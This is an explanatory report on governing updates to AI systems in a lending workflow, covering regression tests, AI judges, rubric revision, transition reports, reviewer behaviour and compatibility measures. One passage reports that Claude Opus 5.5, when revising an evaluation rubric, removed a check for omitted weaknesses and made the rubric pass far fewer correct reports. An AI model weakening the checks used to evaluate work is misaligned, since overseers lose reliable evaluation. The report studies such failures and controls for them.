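Balachandran shows that the number of labels needed grows roughly with ρ²/ε², and that no valid method can improve on that rate. Without first checking where the versions disagree, the number grows with ρ/ε². Checking first therefore saves the largest share of labels when the versions rarely disagree.

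Balachandran ran thousands of simulated audits on 715 updates to small classifiers of text, documents and images. With a one-point tolerance, 56 percent of the 1,672 audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. Another 163 audits, with disagreement rates above one percent, needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every case. The procedure raised an alarm in 651 of 660 runs where the new version was at least two points worse, and never for an update that was no worse. It performed similarly on 70 updates to language models, but the largest of these models had 1.4 billion parameters. The mathematics doesn't depend on model size, though updates to larger models may produce more disagreements and so need more labels.

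The guarantee depends on conditions that a lender could easily break:

- Whether an answer is correct must depend on the recommendation alone. This suits yes/no recommendations but not written summaries.
- Staff must choose which cases to label without knowing how they turned out. If they add files because applicants complained, the guarantee no longer holds. They should investigate those complaints separately.
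- The mix of cases must stay stable. Under simulated bursts of change, the interval missed the true value in 15.9 percent of runs instead of at most 5 percent. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases cut the misses to 6.5 percent of those shorter periods.

A "safe" verdict also allows some loss. Five successive updates that each lose 0.8 points would all pass at a one-point tolerance, for a total loss of 4 points. Balachandran's method can limit the chance of a false verdict across a series of updates, but it would not prevent this loss, because all five verdicts would be true. The lender should therefore keep the first approved version's answers to a fixed set of files and compare every later version's answers with those as well.

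The verdict also concerns an average. The lender can ask for separate verdicts on groups it names in advance, such as self-employed applicants, but these don't protect against problems in a group nobody thought to name.

### When an AI judge marks the summaries

Two model versions rarely write the same summary word for word, so almost every file counts as a disagreement. Reading them all takes a long time, so many developers have another language model, known as a judge, mark the output against a rubric. A lender that does this can change the standard by changing the judge or the rubric, even if the model being tested stays the same.

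*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of rubric affects which reports pass. Judges marked security reports on 12 invented cloud systems with planted flaws, and a report passed only if it met every check in the rubric. With the same reports and judge, about 96 percent of correct reports passed under hand-written rubrics and about 4 percent under model-written ones. Nearly all the model-written checks that correct reports failed were for something the task did not require. Small errors in a rubric also add up. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5 percent of good reports, independently of one another, only about 60 percent of good reports pass.

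Claude Opus 5.5 made the hand-written rubric worse when asked to improve it. After four rounds of revision, the rubric passed 6 or 11 percent of correct reports, depending on the run, down from 97 percent. Another rubric, which Opus had revised using human labels, included a check for whether a report had left out any other real weakness. Opus removed that check from nearly every later version, once calling it vague, and the share of unforeseen omissions caught fell from 100 percent to 25 percent or less. If a similar revision removed the question about missing income from the lender's rubric, more summaries would pass and the model writing them would seem to have improved.

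Revisions to a rubric therefore need the same control as revisions to a prompt. Asgari and colleagues first tried a regression gate, which accepts a revision if results on a set of labelled reports do not get worse. The gate restored the original rubric in nine of ten series of revisions. In the remaining series, it accepted a revision that changed no verdicts for the four systems with labelled reports but reduced the share of correct reports that passed from 95.8 to 70.8 percent for the other eight systems.

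The most reliable results came from combining two other rules. The first freezes every check that came from a person or from human labels. The second divides responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks that failed it, counting it as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. It then stops a reviser from deleting a check that was the only one to catch a flaw, or from adding a check that fails a correct report. Together, the rules kept nine of the ten series within five points of their starting quality. On a public dataset of human-labelled summaries, they recovered only about half of what revision had lost, so the lender would still need its own labelled examples.

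The judge model can also change. Asgari and colleagues found that swapping one Claude judge for another moved the pass rate by only a few points when the checks were yes/no. Scores on a scale varied far more between judges. When reports needed five out of five to pass, Haiku passed 12.5 percent of the correct reports and Opus passed 79.2 percent.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a more serious failure when they replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the judge of 300 research proposals and kept the rubric the same. The new judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the top-30-percent selection changed. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read a few would probably not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known examples before relying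 on it. If its scores have merely shifted, the lender can recalibrate them. If it ranks the examples in a different order, the lender has to rescore earlier work, and if it no longer separates good from bad, the lender should not use it.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a similar check that runs continuously. The current judge repeatedly rescores a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Because the examples never change, a lasting shift in their scores points to a change in the judge. The check detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, a common practice, gave false alarms in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed.

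### A report on the transition

A regression test shows that output has changed, but not why. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a transition report for each significant update. The report identifies the two versions and describes what the developer did to turn one into the other. It also gives the measured change in behaviour, the evidence for what caused it and the questions still open.

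Their example is a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, which they deliberately trained further on bad medical advice. The behaviour measure, *B*, is how often the model recommends urgent care, as a percentage of 93 prompts that describe urgent symptoms. They measured it by searching the answers for set phrases.

| Model | *B* |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% |
| Trained on bad advice | 10.8% |
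| Trained on correct advice (placebo) | 36.6% |
| Trained on bad advice, layer 22 patched | 22.6% |
| Trained on bad advice, layer 3 patched | 7.5% |

The placebo model had the same kind of extra training, but on correct advice. If extra training of any kind made the model less likely to recommend urgent care, *B* should have fallen in the placebo model too. It rose instead, though not by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that the bad advice caused the fall in the other model.

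Patching tests where in the model the change took effect. The model processes text in 24 successive layers, and the original and badly trained versions differed most at layer 22. When Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced the badly trained model's internal values at that layer with the original's while it was answering, *B* rose to 22.6 percent, recovering about two thirds of the fall. Patching layer 3 gave no such recovery, and putting the badly trained model's values into layer 22 of the original lowered *B* to 10.8 percent. This is good evidence that layer 22 helped cause the fall, although the partial recovery suggests it was not the only cause.

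Ciaperoni and colleagues want companies to require such comparisons before release, so that a committee could hold back an update like this one until it was fixed. Their example is an easy case, because they caused the harm themselves and knew what to look for. They list the point in training at which the behaviour changed as an open question, and state that their report does not establish legal compliance.

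A lender that rents GPT-6 Luna cannot patch its layers, so the provider would have to supply that part of the report. But the lender can choose its own *B* and measure it before and after an update. For example, *B* could be the share of files with overtime pay in which the summary mentions that pay.

Even after testing, an organisation should be careful about saying what caused a change in the model's behaviour. In a test that used only the models' answers, Ciaperoni and colleagues added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt. The original model, a version of Llama, then recommended urgent care more often, while the answers of the model trained on bad medical advice barely changed. The answers of a model trained on creative writing didn't change significantly either, so the researchers could not attribute the lack of change to the medical training.

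### Cases outside the test set, and the people who use the output

The main objection to relying on tests is that passing them doesn't show how the model will handle cases outside the test set or what people will do with its output. Results don't carry over reliably from one task to another. The Mistral judge that gave nearly every research proposal the same score could still tell good from bad in code reviews. A test set drawn from last quarter's loan files may also include nobody who earns a living through a delivery app, even if this quarter's files include dozens. And if the new version makes the same recommendations but writes summaries twice as long, it could pass every accuracy test while the underwriter starts to skim the summaries.

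Defenders of testing reply that the lender can test on live cases and across the whole workflow. A shadow run picks up new kinds of applicants as they apply, provided there are enough of them. If one applicant in 5,000 has an unusual pension, the lender can expect only two such applicants in 10,000 files.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, proposes testing the whole workflow, including the guardrails, the software that coordinates the model, and the surrounding application. Zhou's risk categories include instability caused by new models, revised prompts and updated documents. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a gate that scores policy compliance, case routing and workflow success. In trials on two sets of tickets, a deliberately faulty prompt cut the policy score by more than 0.9 and workflow success by about 0.3, and the gate rejected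 it both times. The routing score rose slightly, so a test of routing alone would have missed the fault. A fault that large is easy to catch, so the trials are weaker evidence that the gate would catch subtle ones.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed more than 20 internal releases of one application over four weeks. The gate held back a version that cited its sources inadequately, and no version that passed led to a rollback in later runs. This is encouraging, but four weeks is a short period, and the gate's own criteria defined what counted as a problem.

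The lender can also include the underwriter in its tests by giving her closed files with the new version's summaries and recording which documents she opens and what she decides. This would probably reveal the skimming, though she may take more care when she knows someone is watching, or less when no applicant is waiting for an answer. A shadow run cannot test her behaviour, because nobody acts on the new version's output.

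The usual trigger for running the tests is a technical change. Letting junior officers close declined files is not a technical change, so nobody would have a reason to rerun the tests. Even if someone did, the model would pass.

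## The case for tracking the whole decision process

The lender's junior officers now refuse applicants whom the senior underwriter would have accepted, and neither a version log nor a regression test shows it. People who want to track the whole decision process argue from cases like this:

1. The law holds the lender to its decisions, whoever built the model.
2. A decision depends on the case evidence, on who has authority, on how reviewers behave and on the path the file takes, as well as on the model.
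3. Each of these can change while the model stays the same.
4. A version log can therefore be complete and still miss the change that matters most to applicants.

Few people dispute that an organisation remains responsible for decisions it hands to an AI system. According to Mondaq's *EU Consults On New GMP Rules For AI In Pharma Manufacturing*, a drug maker that buys AI from an outside supplier would keep full regulatory responsibility under the EU's proposed rules. Erpenbach writes that handing a decision to a system does not discharge an organisation's responsibility, even if the organisation documents the handover carefully.

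Defenders of version tracking can also accept the second and third steps. They would say other controls already cover the rest, since the lender's staffing rules determine who closes files and its credit policy sets the threshold. People who prefer behavioural tests can accept both steps too, and would widen the tests to the whole workflow, as Zhou proposes, to detect a bad prompt or document as well.

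The disagreement is over whether one review should cover all these changes. If each department controls its own changes, they can all follow their rules without anyone asking whether the model's approval depended on the old arrangement. The head of lending may have complied with every staffing rule when she reassigned the declined files, because those rules don't cover the model.

Medicines inspectors have drafted a rule with this wider scope. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a proposed addition to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines, would put the tested model, the system around it and the whole process it assists under change control. A company would have to document any change to these, decide whether to retest the model, and justify any decision not to. The draft excludes language models from critical uses. It is not yet law, and Scilife, a software vendor, reports that the inspectors aim to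 deliver a final text in the last quarter of 2026.

### When the approval stays and the role changes

Erpenbach gives the example of a company that adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them. Ranking carries different legal exposure, but the register still lists the model as an approved summariser.

Something similar could happen at the lender. Suppose a manager sorts the recommended declines by score, so that the underwriter starts with the applicants just below the threshold. In a busy month she never reaches the bottom of the list, and the applicants there give up and borrow elsewhere. The committee approved the score as a basis for recommendations, but the score now also determines who gets a human review, even though the model, prompt and threshold haven't changed.

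Erpenbach's remedy is functional continuity review, a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when the organisation approved it. The review checks whether the required steps still apply to the right thing, whereas an ordinary process control checks whether staff followed them. Erpenbach advises boards to ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and to record each time whether its role is still the approved one. A material model update, a change of provider or a new connection to other software may reopen the approval between reviews. She intends these measures to supplement approval workflows and audit trails, which she considers indispensable.

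Erpenbach has no data on how often roles shift in this way. A periodic check can also come late. If the manager began sorting a list in February, a review held every January would not catch it for almost a year. The lender therefore needs signals between reviews. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists evidence of deviation from approved use among the signals that compliance staff should monitor in a clinical setting. At the lender, a useful signal would be any request to the IT department to show or use the score somewhere new.

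### Which parts of an approval a change reopens

If every change reopened the whole approval, the lender would never finish reviewing. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers a way to limit the work. The central idea is *projectibility*, which is whether evidence from observed cases justifies a particular claim about cases not yet observed.

An approval usually rests on a chain of several such claims. For example, one might be that the model does well on a benchmark, so it should do well on the organisation's own cases. Another might be that reviewers catch most of its remaining errors, so the final work should be good enough to use. Reynolds describes the starting point and conclusion of each claim on five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. Two claims connect only if the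 conclusion of the first matches the starting point of the second on all five, or if someone has separate evidence to account for the difference.

Reynolds illustrates this with an imaginary law firm in Ontario that wants an AI system to draft research memos, which lawyers then check line by line. The firm tests 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods, and will tolerate substantive defects in at most 3 percent of checked memos. For termination clauses, the lawyers reduce the number of defective memos from 38 to 1. The true defect rate is then below 2.35 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the firm can approve this use. The notice period use fails because 18 of 52 defective memos get past the lawyers, and two memos cite a source that can't be found. The firm has no evidence about a later model or a later index of its legal database, so its approval doesn't extend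 to either.

When something changes, the firm has to reopen the claims whose object, conditions or assumptions are different, but it can keep the rest of its evidence. Reynolds counts a revised prompt, a new type of request, another office and a changed review procedure among the triggers, alongside a new model. Applied to the lender, the rule works roughly like this:

| Change | What the lender has to show again | What it can keep |
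|---|---|---|
| New model version | Summaries and scores are accurate enough; the underwriter still catches the errors | Test files, correct answers and marking rules |
| New guidance note | Output is right for the applicants the note concerns | Results for other applicants, if a sample shows no effect on them |
| Lower threshold | The extra files can safely go through unread | Results on the accuracy of the scores |
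| Junior officers close declined files | They correct wrong declines as often as she did | All evidence about the model's output |

The junior officers would trigger a review here even though no software has changed. The review would be fairly small, because the lender could leave the model alone and have the senior underwriter reread a sample of the files the junior officers closed.

After a model update, earlier evidence about how well the underwriter corrects the model's errors may also no longer apply. Suppose that in every 1,000 recommended declines, the old version was wrong about 100 and the underwriter corrected 90, leaving 10 wrong refusals. The new version is wrong about only 60, so 6 would remain if she still corrected 90 percent. But the new version may write fluent summaries that omit a second income without leaving a visible gap. If she corrects only half of its errors, 30 wrong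 refusals remain, three times as many as before the update.

Reynolds expresses the general point in a formula, where *B* is a system's benchmark result, *D* is the state of the draft and *Z* is the state of the work after review:

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*), summed over every possible draft outcome *d*

The first factor is the chance of a final error given the draft and the benchmark result of the system that wrote it. An organisation often knows only the chance given the draft alone, either averaged over several systems or measured on an old one. It can safely use that figure instead if reviewers are equally good at catching every system's errors, but it has to check that they are.

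The law firm's results are hypothetical, and Reynolds has not tested the method on real deployments. The method also depends on someone thinking of the differences that might matter. If the credit committee had never written down that a senior underwriter would review declines, nobody would have known that reassigning those files affected the approval.

### Signs of change while the model stays the same

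To apply this rule, the lender has to notice changes in the other elements of the process. Each has its own signs.

Case evidence can change when someone edits the document collection. Suppose an employee uploads a draft of next year's credit policy beside the current one. The model starts to quote the draft, and the underwriter reads summaries that apply an affordability rule the lender hasn't adopted. The lender can spot this by tracking which documents the summaries cite and checking any that are new or unapproved. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews assisted by AI, calls for reassessment in such cases because a model's suitability can change when the collection, the prompt or the interface does.

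The cases can also change without anyone editing anything. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI in government, gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may handle long COVID claims badly.

Moving a threshold changes decision authority. If the lender lowers its threshold from 0.80 to 0.75, the change shows up as a larger share of files decided without a human. That share can also rise because better applicants have applied, so the lender should run the same set of past files through both thresholds to see how much of the rise comes from the new threshold.

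Thresholds may also move back and forth. Palamadai Chandrasekaran notes that an organisation could send more cases to human review during audit periods. An auditor who looked only at files from those periods would then see more human review than most applicants get.

Reviewer behaviour can change without anyone deciding to change it. In *Auditable Authority*, a consultant's design guide, Townsend describes how AI that helps someone do a job gradually comes to do the job while the person reviews it, until the person simply approves its work. Each step feels like a sensible saving because the output is good. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) similarly describes underwriters who, after ten years with a recommendation engine, no longer exercise the independent judgement against which the organisation first evaluated it. Neither work measures how common this is.

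If the lender's underwriter had begun to accept the model's recommendations routinely, she would spend less time on each file, open the payslips less often and overrule fewer declines. She could also do all three because the model has improved and she has less to correct. To tell the difference, the lender can give a sample of her files to a second underwriter who hasn't seen the recommendations. If the second underwriter approves many of the applications that the first declined on the model's recommendation, the first has been accepting its recommendations routinely.

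A change to a decision tool can remove some of the options it can recommend before a person sees the case. The US immigration agency ICE uses a risk tool to advise its officers on whether to detain or release people. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first to make the tool's method public. According to the plaintiffs in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a US federal court case, the tool could originally recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond or referral to a supervisor. A complaint by the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, alleges that by mid-2017 ICE had altered the tool so that it could no longer recommend either kind of release.

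Officers still took part in each decision, but *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that they kept following the tool's recommendations as its release recommendations disappeared. Before that, they had overridden well over half of its recommendations to release someone and almost none of its recommendations to detain.

This pattern can make an override rate misleading. Once a tool stops making the recommendations that officers often rejected, the overall rate falls even if no officer has changed her mind, which may look like growing trust in the tool. A more informative check is to list the outcomes the system can recommend and the reviewer can choose, and compare that list with the one from the original approval. If a once-common outcome drops to zero, someone should explain why.

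ICE allegedly changed the tool itself, so a log of the tool's versions might have shown that something had changed. The lender could produce the same effect without changing the model, by removing "offer a smaller loan" from the underwriter's screen. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of automated research systems, lists what to record wherever a model's output determines the next step: the model version, the state of the input, the rule or threshold, and the branch the case followed. If every record includes the branch, the lender can count how many files followed each one each month.

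### One review rule, several queues

A prompt change can also alter the decision path by changing which cases a person sees. *Beyond accuracy* tested this with 1,200 questions from members of parliament to the UK prime minister. GPT-4o sorted them into 21 policy topics under eight configurations, which differed, for example, in whether the prompt included examples or asked the model to reason first. Human coders had already assigned a topic to each question.

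The eight configurations were about equally accurate, agreeing with the human coders on 68.2 to 70.3 percent of questions. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yet for 24.3 percent of the questions, the configurations did not all assign the same topic.

The study then applied one review rule to every configuration. Each answer had a score based on the probabilities the model gave to the possible topic codes, and any answer scoring below 0.99 would go to a human reviewer:

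| Configuration | Sent for review | Agreement with human coders, all answers | Agreement, answers not sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

Across all eight configurations, the share of answers sent for review ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 percent. About 125 answers that differed from the human coding would have gone through without review under the default, compared with about 370 with reasoning first. A regression test of accuracy alone would have detected almost no change, even though the reviewers' workload fell from about 430 answers to about 11.

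Part of this result probably comes from how the study obtained its scores. It read the probability at one chosen point in the output, which may come before the final answer when the model reasons first. The score may then have little to do with the model's confidence in that answer, so the study doesn't show that reasoning makes models more confident. The routing was also hypothetical and covered only one task and one model. Results survive for only eight of the original 17 configurations because someone deleted the cloud environment that held the raw outputs.

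If a lender's developer asks the model to reason before scoring, the change may break a review rule that depends on the old output format, and no error message would appear. The lender would see the problem quickly if it monitored the number of files reaching the underwriter each week.

### Cost, trivial alarms and watching staff

Tracking all this costs more than storing a version name. The lender has to count routes, check citations and pay a second underwriter to reread files. Reynolds concedes that a full audit can be expensive. Defenders of process tracking reply that the effort can depend on the stakes. A firm that can't afford the full study could check a modest number of closed files, run the system in parallel for a while and log incidents. Reynolds accepts this as support for a narrower approval, with the untested risks listed as unresolved. PIC/S also bases the amount of work on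 the risk to patients, product quality and data.

Srivastava and Sah turn this into a rule. An organisation should go ahead with a decision *D* only if its confidence in *D*, given the evidence *E*, exceeds a threshold τ, written Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*). The organisation sets τ in advance, higher where an error would do more harm. Srivastava and Sah also want the organisation to renew evidence according to how quickly it goes out of date, instead of once a year by habit. They don't provide a way to measure confidence, so a committee would have to judge it. The rule would still stop the committee from lowering its standard after seeing a disappointing result.

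Too many reviews are also a problem. If every corrected typo in a guidance note starts one, staff will soon approve them without reading them. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that avoids this problem for individual actions such as payments. For each decision, it records a complete list of the inputs, including the case facts, the thresholds and the rules on who may act. It holds the action and makes the decision again only if an item on the list changes. Changing an item back does not restore the old decision, because the log still contains the change.

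The lender could attach a similar list to the model's approval, with entries such as "a senior underwriter reviews every decline". It would then flag the reassigned files but not a new office printer. Someone would still have to decide which edits to listed documents count as minor, such as correcting a typing error. A list of inputs also would not reveal that the underwriter has stopped opening the payslips.

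To find that out, the lender has to monitor an employee, and she may reasonably object. A record of every document she opens, and for how long, could easily end up in her performance review. If she expects that, she may leave payslips open on her screen while she does something else, which would make the measurement worthless. Under the PIC/S draft, a company that tests a model less because a person checks its output would monitor that person's training and consistency as it would in any other manual process. The comparison is fair for a factory that already samples its inspectors' work, but this monitoring would be new to a lender that has never done so. Such a lender should probably report the figures for the team as a whole, keep them out of decisions about pay and tell the staff what it collects. If there is only one senior underwriter, team figures would identify her, so rereading a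 sample of decisions is a better choice than logging her clicks.

### Shared responsibility and comparison between organisations

When several groups share a process, it may end up with nobody in charge. One engineer can be responsible for an entry in a version log. But a change in how the lender handles declines might concern the head of lending, the IT department, the credit committee and the software vendor, and each may assume another has checked it.

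*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* answers this with a proposed dossier for each government AI system that identifies who owns the system, who can authorise changes, who reviews its performance and where staff should take a problem. Srivastava and Sah divide the work similarly. The teams that run the system produce the evidence, an independent function such as internal audit verifies it, and a board or committee sets the threshold and settles conflicts. At the lender, the head of lending could still reassign files, but she would first have to tell the person responsible for the model's approval. In a small firm, one employee may do two of these jobs, which would make the verification less independent.

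Process records are also hard to compare, because the way an underwriter reads a file has no equivalent of a version name. If the override rate is 8 percent at one bank and 20 percent at another, the difference might reflect different models, applicants or definitions of an override.

Srivastava and Sah's invented example of two hospitals suggests that comparing versions isn't enough either. Both hospitals use the same diagnostic model and report 94 percent accuracy. The first introduced it through a randomised rollout, records every time a clinician disagrees with it and monitors whether the model's stated confidence remains reliable. The second let clinicians use it as they liked and kept only the accuracy figure. Someone comparing only the model and its accuracy would see no difference between the hospitals, but only the first can defend its decision to keep using the model.

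The dossier in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would make some comparison possible, because every agency would fill in the same headings, including a log of changes to the model, its data sources and the processing steps before and after the model. An outsider could see, for example, that one agency retrained its model and another changed its data. To compare how well their reviewers work, the agencies would also have to define an override in the same way and test their reviewers on similar cases.

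## How reviewers and their authority affect decisions after an update

The lender's underwriter has learned to check for the old model's usual mistakes, such as leaving out overtime pay, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. If she then misses enough of the new model's errors, applicants may be worse off even though it makes fewer errors than the old one.

### Expectations learned from the old version

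Hatherley argues that update opacity is most serious for users who know the old version well and trust it. Unlike new colleagues, they have built a mental model through use of when to rely on the system and when to check it, and they may have to unlearn it after an update.

In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. She can't assume the later one is better, because an update that helps on average can still cause harm in particular cases. Hatherley expects some users to accept the new output anyway, because they are tired or suppose newer means better. This would be automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking more information.

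One objection is that human experts change their minds too, and that medical guidelines change without every doctor learning why. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague for her reasons, and that a model may influence far more decisions than one colleague. He accepts that unexplained changes by people also do harm, as when shifting advice on protective equipment confused doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A language model will also answer questions about its reasons, but a new version's explanation of why it handled a case differently is a guess unless it has a record of how the old version handled that case.

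There is some experimental evidence that updates disrupt people's work. Hatherley reports that Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that the accuracy of people working with an AI system fell sharply after an update, then returned to its earlier level as they learned how the new version behaved. The experiment is older than the language models that lenders now rent, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what an underwriter would experience today. The timing still matters for the lender, because people who apply just after an update are affected by any mistakes the underwriter makes while learning the new version.

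### Telling reviewers about a change

*Update Opacity* describes a hypothetical case in emergency stroke care. A hospital's AI system reads brain scans and clinical details, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring the patient to a specialist centre, or monitoring and re-evaluating. Doctors have little time and rely on what they have learned about the system over eight months of use. Then a software upgrade changes the scanners' output, and the provider retrains the model on newer cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, and the change stays within the limits of the original assessment. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and more of its borderline recommendations flip.

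Four days after the update, a doctor who hasn't heard about it keeps a patient under observation when the patient should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system's behaviour had changed.

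Announcing every update would not solve this, because staff would soon stop reading the announcements. *Update Opacity* therefore proposes a threshold. The organisation chooses a set of measurements, such as accuracy, stability across patient groups and the effectiveness of human oversight. It takes them at deployment, *t*₀, and again after each update, *t*ᵢ. It tells users about the update if

Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*t*ᵢ)) > ε

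Here **m** is the list of measurements, Δ is a measure of the distance between two such lists, and ε is the threshold. The organisation sets ε low enough to catch changes that are permitted but could still affect how people use the system. The simplest version of Δ adds up the absolute differences. For the lender, the calculation might look like this:

| Measurement | At deployment | After update | Difference |
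|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that are correct | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Share of self-employed applicants recommended for decline | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Share of summaries that mention overtime when there is some | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Total | | | 0.14 |

With ε at 0.10, the lender would tell the underwriter about the update. If it had measured only accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01 and it would not have told her. The same could happen at the hospital, where overall performance improved. Choosing the measurements is therefore at least as important as choosing ε, and *Update Opacity* leaves both choices to each organisation.

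Measuring from deployment prevents a series of small updates from adding up unnoticed. But once the total change passes ε, later versions may keep triggering notices about differences from a version that the underwriter has half forgotten, or never used if she joined last month. The lender could reduce these notices by also comparing each update with the version described in the last notice she received.

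The notice should be short and appear where people work. In the stroke example, a banner in the triage software shows the date of the update and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Managers get a fuller summary and auditors a complete log, and the organisation records who acknowledged the notice. The lender's version could read: "Since 14 January, summaries mention overtime less often. Check the payslips." Hatherley doubts that general notices help much with individual cases, since they don't explain why a particular applicant's result changed, and they add to what users have to read. With this one, the underwriter would at least know where to look. *Update Opacity* leaves testing whether such notices improve decisions to future work.

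### Keeping what the old version got right

The lender can also look for a new version that disturbs the underwriter's expectations less. Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure for this, known as backward trust compatibility:

*C* = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

If the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, the new one is right on 930, and both are right on the same 860, compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6 percent. The new model corrects 70 of the old model's errors and introduces 40 new ones, which are the negative flips that Sheng and Lu tried to predict.

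Those 40 errors are in places where the underwriter has learned to trust the model. Suppose she caught 80 percent of the old model's errors because she knew where to look. Just after the update, she still catches 80 percent of the 30 errors that both versions make, but only 10 percent of the 40 new ones:

| | Model errors | Errors she catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 80 | 20 |
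| New version, just after the update | 70 | 24 + 4 = 28 | 42 |
| New version, once she has learned it | 70 | 56 | 14 |

The updated model makes 30 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, but the number of wrong decisions at first more than doubles. To keep wrong decisions from increasing, the reviewer would have to catch at least 26 of the 40 new errors. The catch rates in this example are invented, so a lender would have to measure its own.

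A more compatible version can be the better choice even if it is less accurate. Suppose another candidate is right on 915 cases, including 890 that the old model got right, for a compatibility of 98.9 percent. With the same catch rates, it leaves 24 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases at first and 17 later. That is 18 fewer than the more accurate version leaves while the reviewer is learning the model, but 3 more afterwards. If she needs 1,000 cases to learn either model, the more accurate one takes another 6,000 to make up for its worse start. A lender that expects another forced switch before then should prefer the more compatible version.

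Hatherley notes that developers often face this trade-off, because higher compatibility tends to limit how much an update can improve performance. The measure also requires agreed correct answers, which some fields lack. Medicine, for example, has no universally accepted definition of sepsis or test for it. Compatibility also counts every lost case equally, even though the new model's mistakes do less harm on files that the underwriter always checks in full.

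### Compatibility for risk scores

Many clinical models produce a risk score without a fixed cut-off. An emergency department may rank its patients by risk, and surgeons may recommend an operation at different levels of risk. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) adapted the measure to such scores in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*. They compare pairs of patients in which one had the outcome, such as dying in hospital, and the other did not. A model orders a pair correctly if it gives the patient who had the outcome the higher risk. Rank-based compatibility is the number of pairs that both versions order correctly, divided by the number that the old version ordered correctly.

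Their small example has 11 patients, who form 30 such pairs. The old version orders 26 pairs correctly and the new one 28. Both order 25 of the same pairs correctly, so rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or about 96 percent. With a cut-off for each version, the older measure gives 8/9, or about 89 percent, for the same patients. In another example, both versions rank every pair correctly, but the older measure gives 50, 75 or 100 percent depending on the new version's cut-off.

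Accuracy sets a lower limit on compatibility. The new version in the first example gets only two pairs wrong, so it can lose at most two of the 26 pairs that the old version got right. Compatibility therefore can't fall below 24/26. In general, if *A* is the share of all pairs that a version orders correctly (known as the AUROC), then

compatibility ≥ (*A*old + *A*new − 1) ÷ *A*old

A large improvement in the model makes a serious loss of compatibility less likely, but errors can still occur where users least expect them.

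Ötles and colleagues also trained new versions to preserve the old version's correct orderings. They tested the method on intensive-care records, predicting deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of care. The method raised rank-based compatibility by 0.019 (95 percent confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) compared with existing ways of selecting an update, without a significant loss of AUROC. The gain is modest, and rank-based compatibility is a proxy for clinicians' expectations, so the effect on their decisions is still unknown.

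The rank-based measure also ignores the size of the scores. If a new version adds ten percentage points to every patient's predicted risk, the order stays the same and compatibility is 100 percent, but a nurse who calls a doctor at 30 percent will call more often. Staff who act at a fixed cut-off therefore need the older measure too. The lender needs both measures because its threshold determines which files go to the underwriter, and a manager may then sort those files by score.

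### Reading an override rate

Compatibility predicts where reviewers might have trouble. To see how they respond, many organisations would look at the override rate, which is easy to count but can mean several things. Suppose the underwriter reviews 1,000 recommended declines before an update and 1,000 after it, and her override rate falls from 9.8 to 5.9 percent. Either of the two "after" rows could explain the fall:

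| | Wrong declines | Wrong declines she overrules | Correct declines she overrules | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 80 | 18 | 9.8% | 38 |
| After: the model is better | 50 | 40 | 19 | 5.9% | 29 |
| After: she checks less | 100 | 41 | 18 | 5.9% | 77 |

In the first case the update worked. In the second, the model makes as many errors as before and she misses most of them, perhaps because someone told her that the new version was better. The override rate is the same in both, while the number of wrong decisions differs by a factor of more than two. In general, with *e* for the model's error rate, *h* for the share of wrong recommendations that she overrules and *f* for the share of correct ones that she overrules,

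override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The lender can't work out *h* from the override rate unless it also knows *e* and *f*. It can estimate all three by having someone establish the right answer for a random sample of reviewed files. The sample needs to include files where the reviewer agreed with the model, because overrides alone would contain none of the errors she missed.

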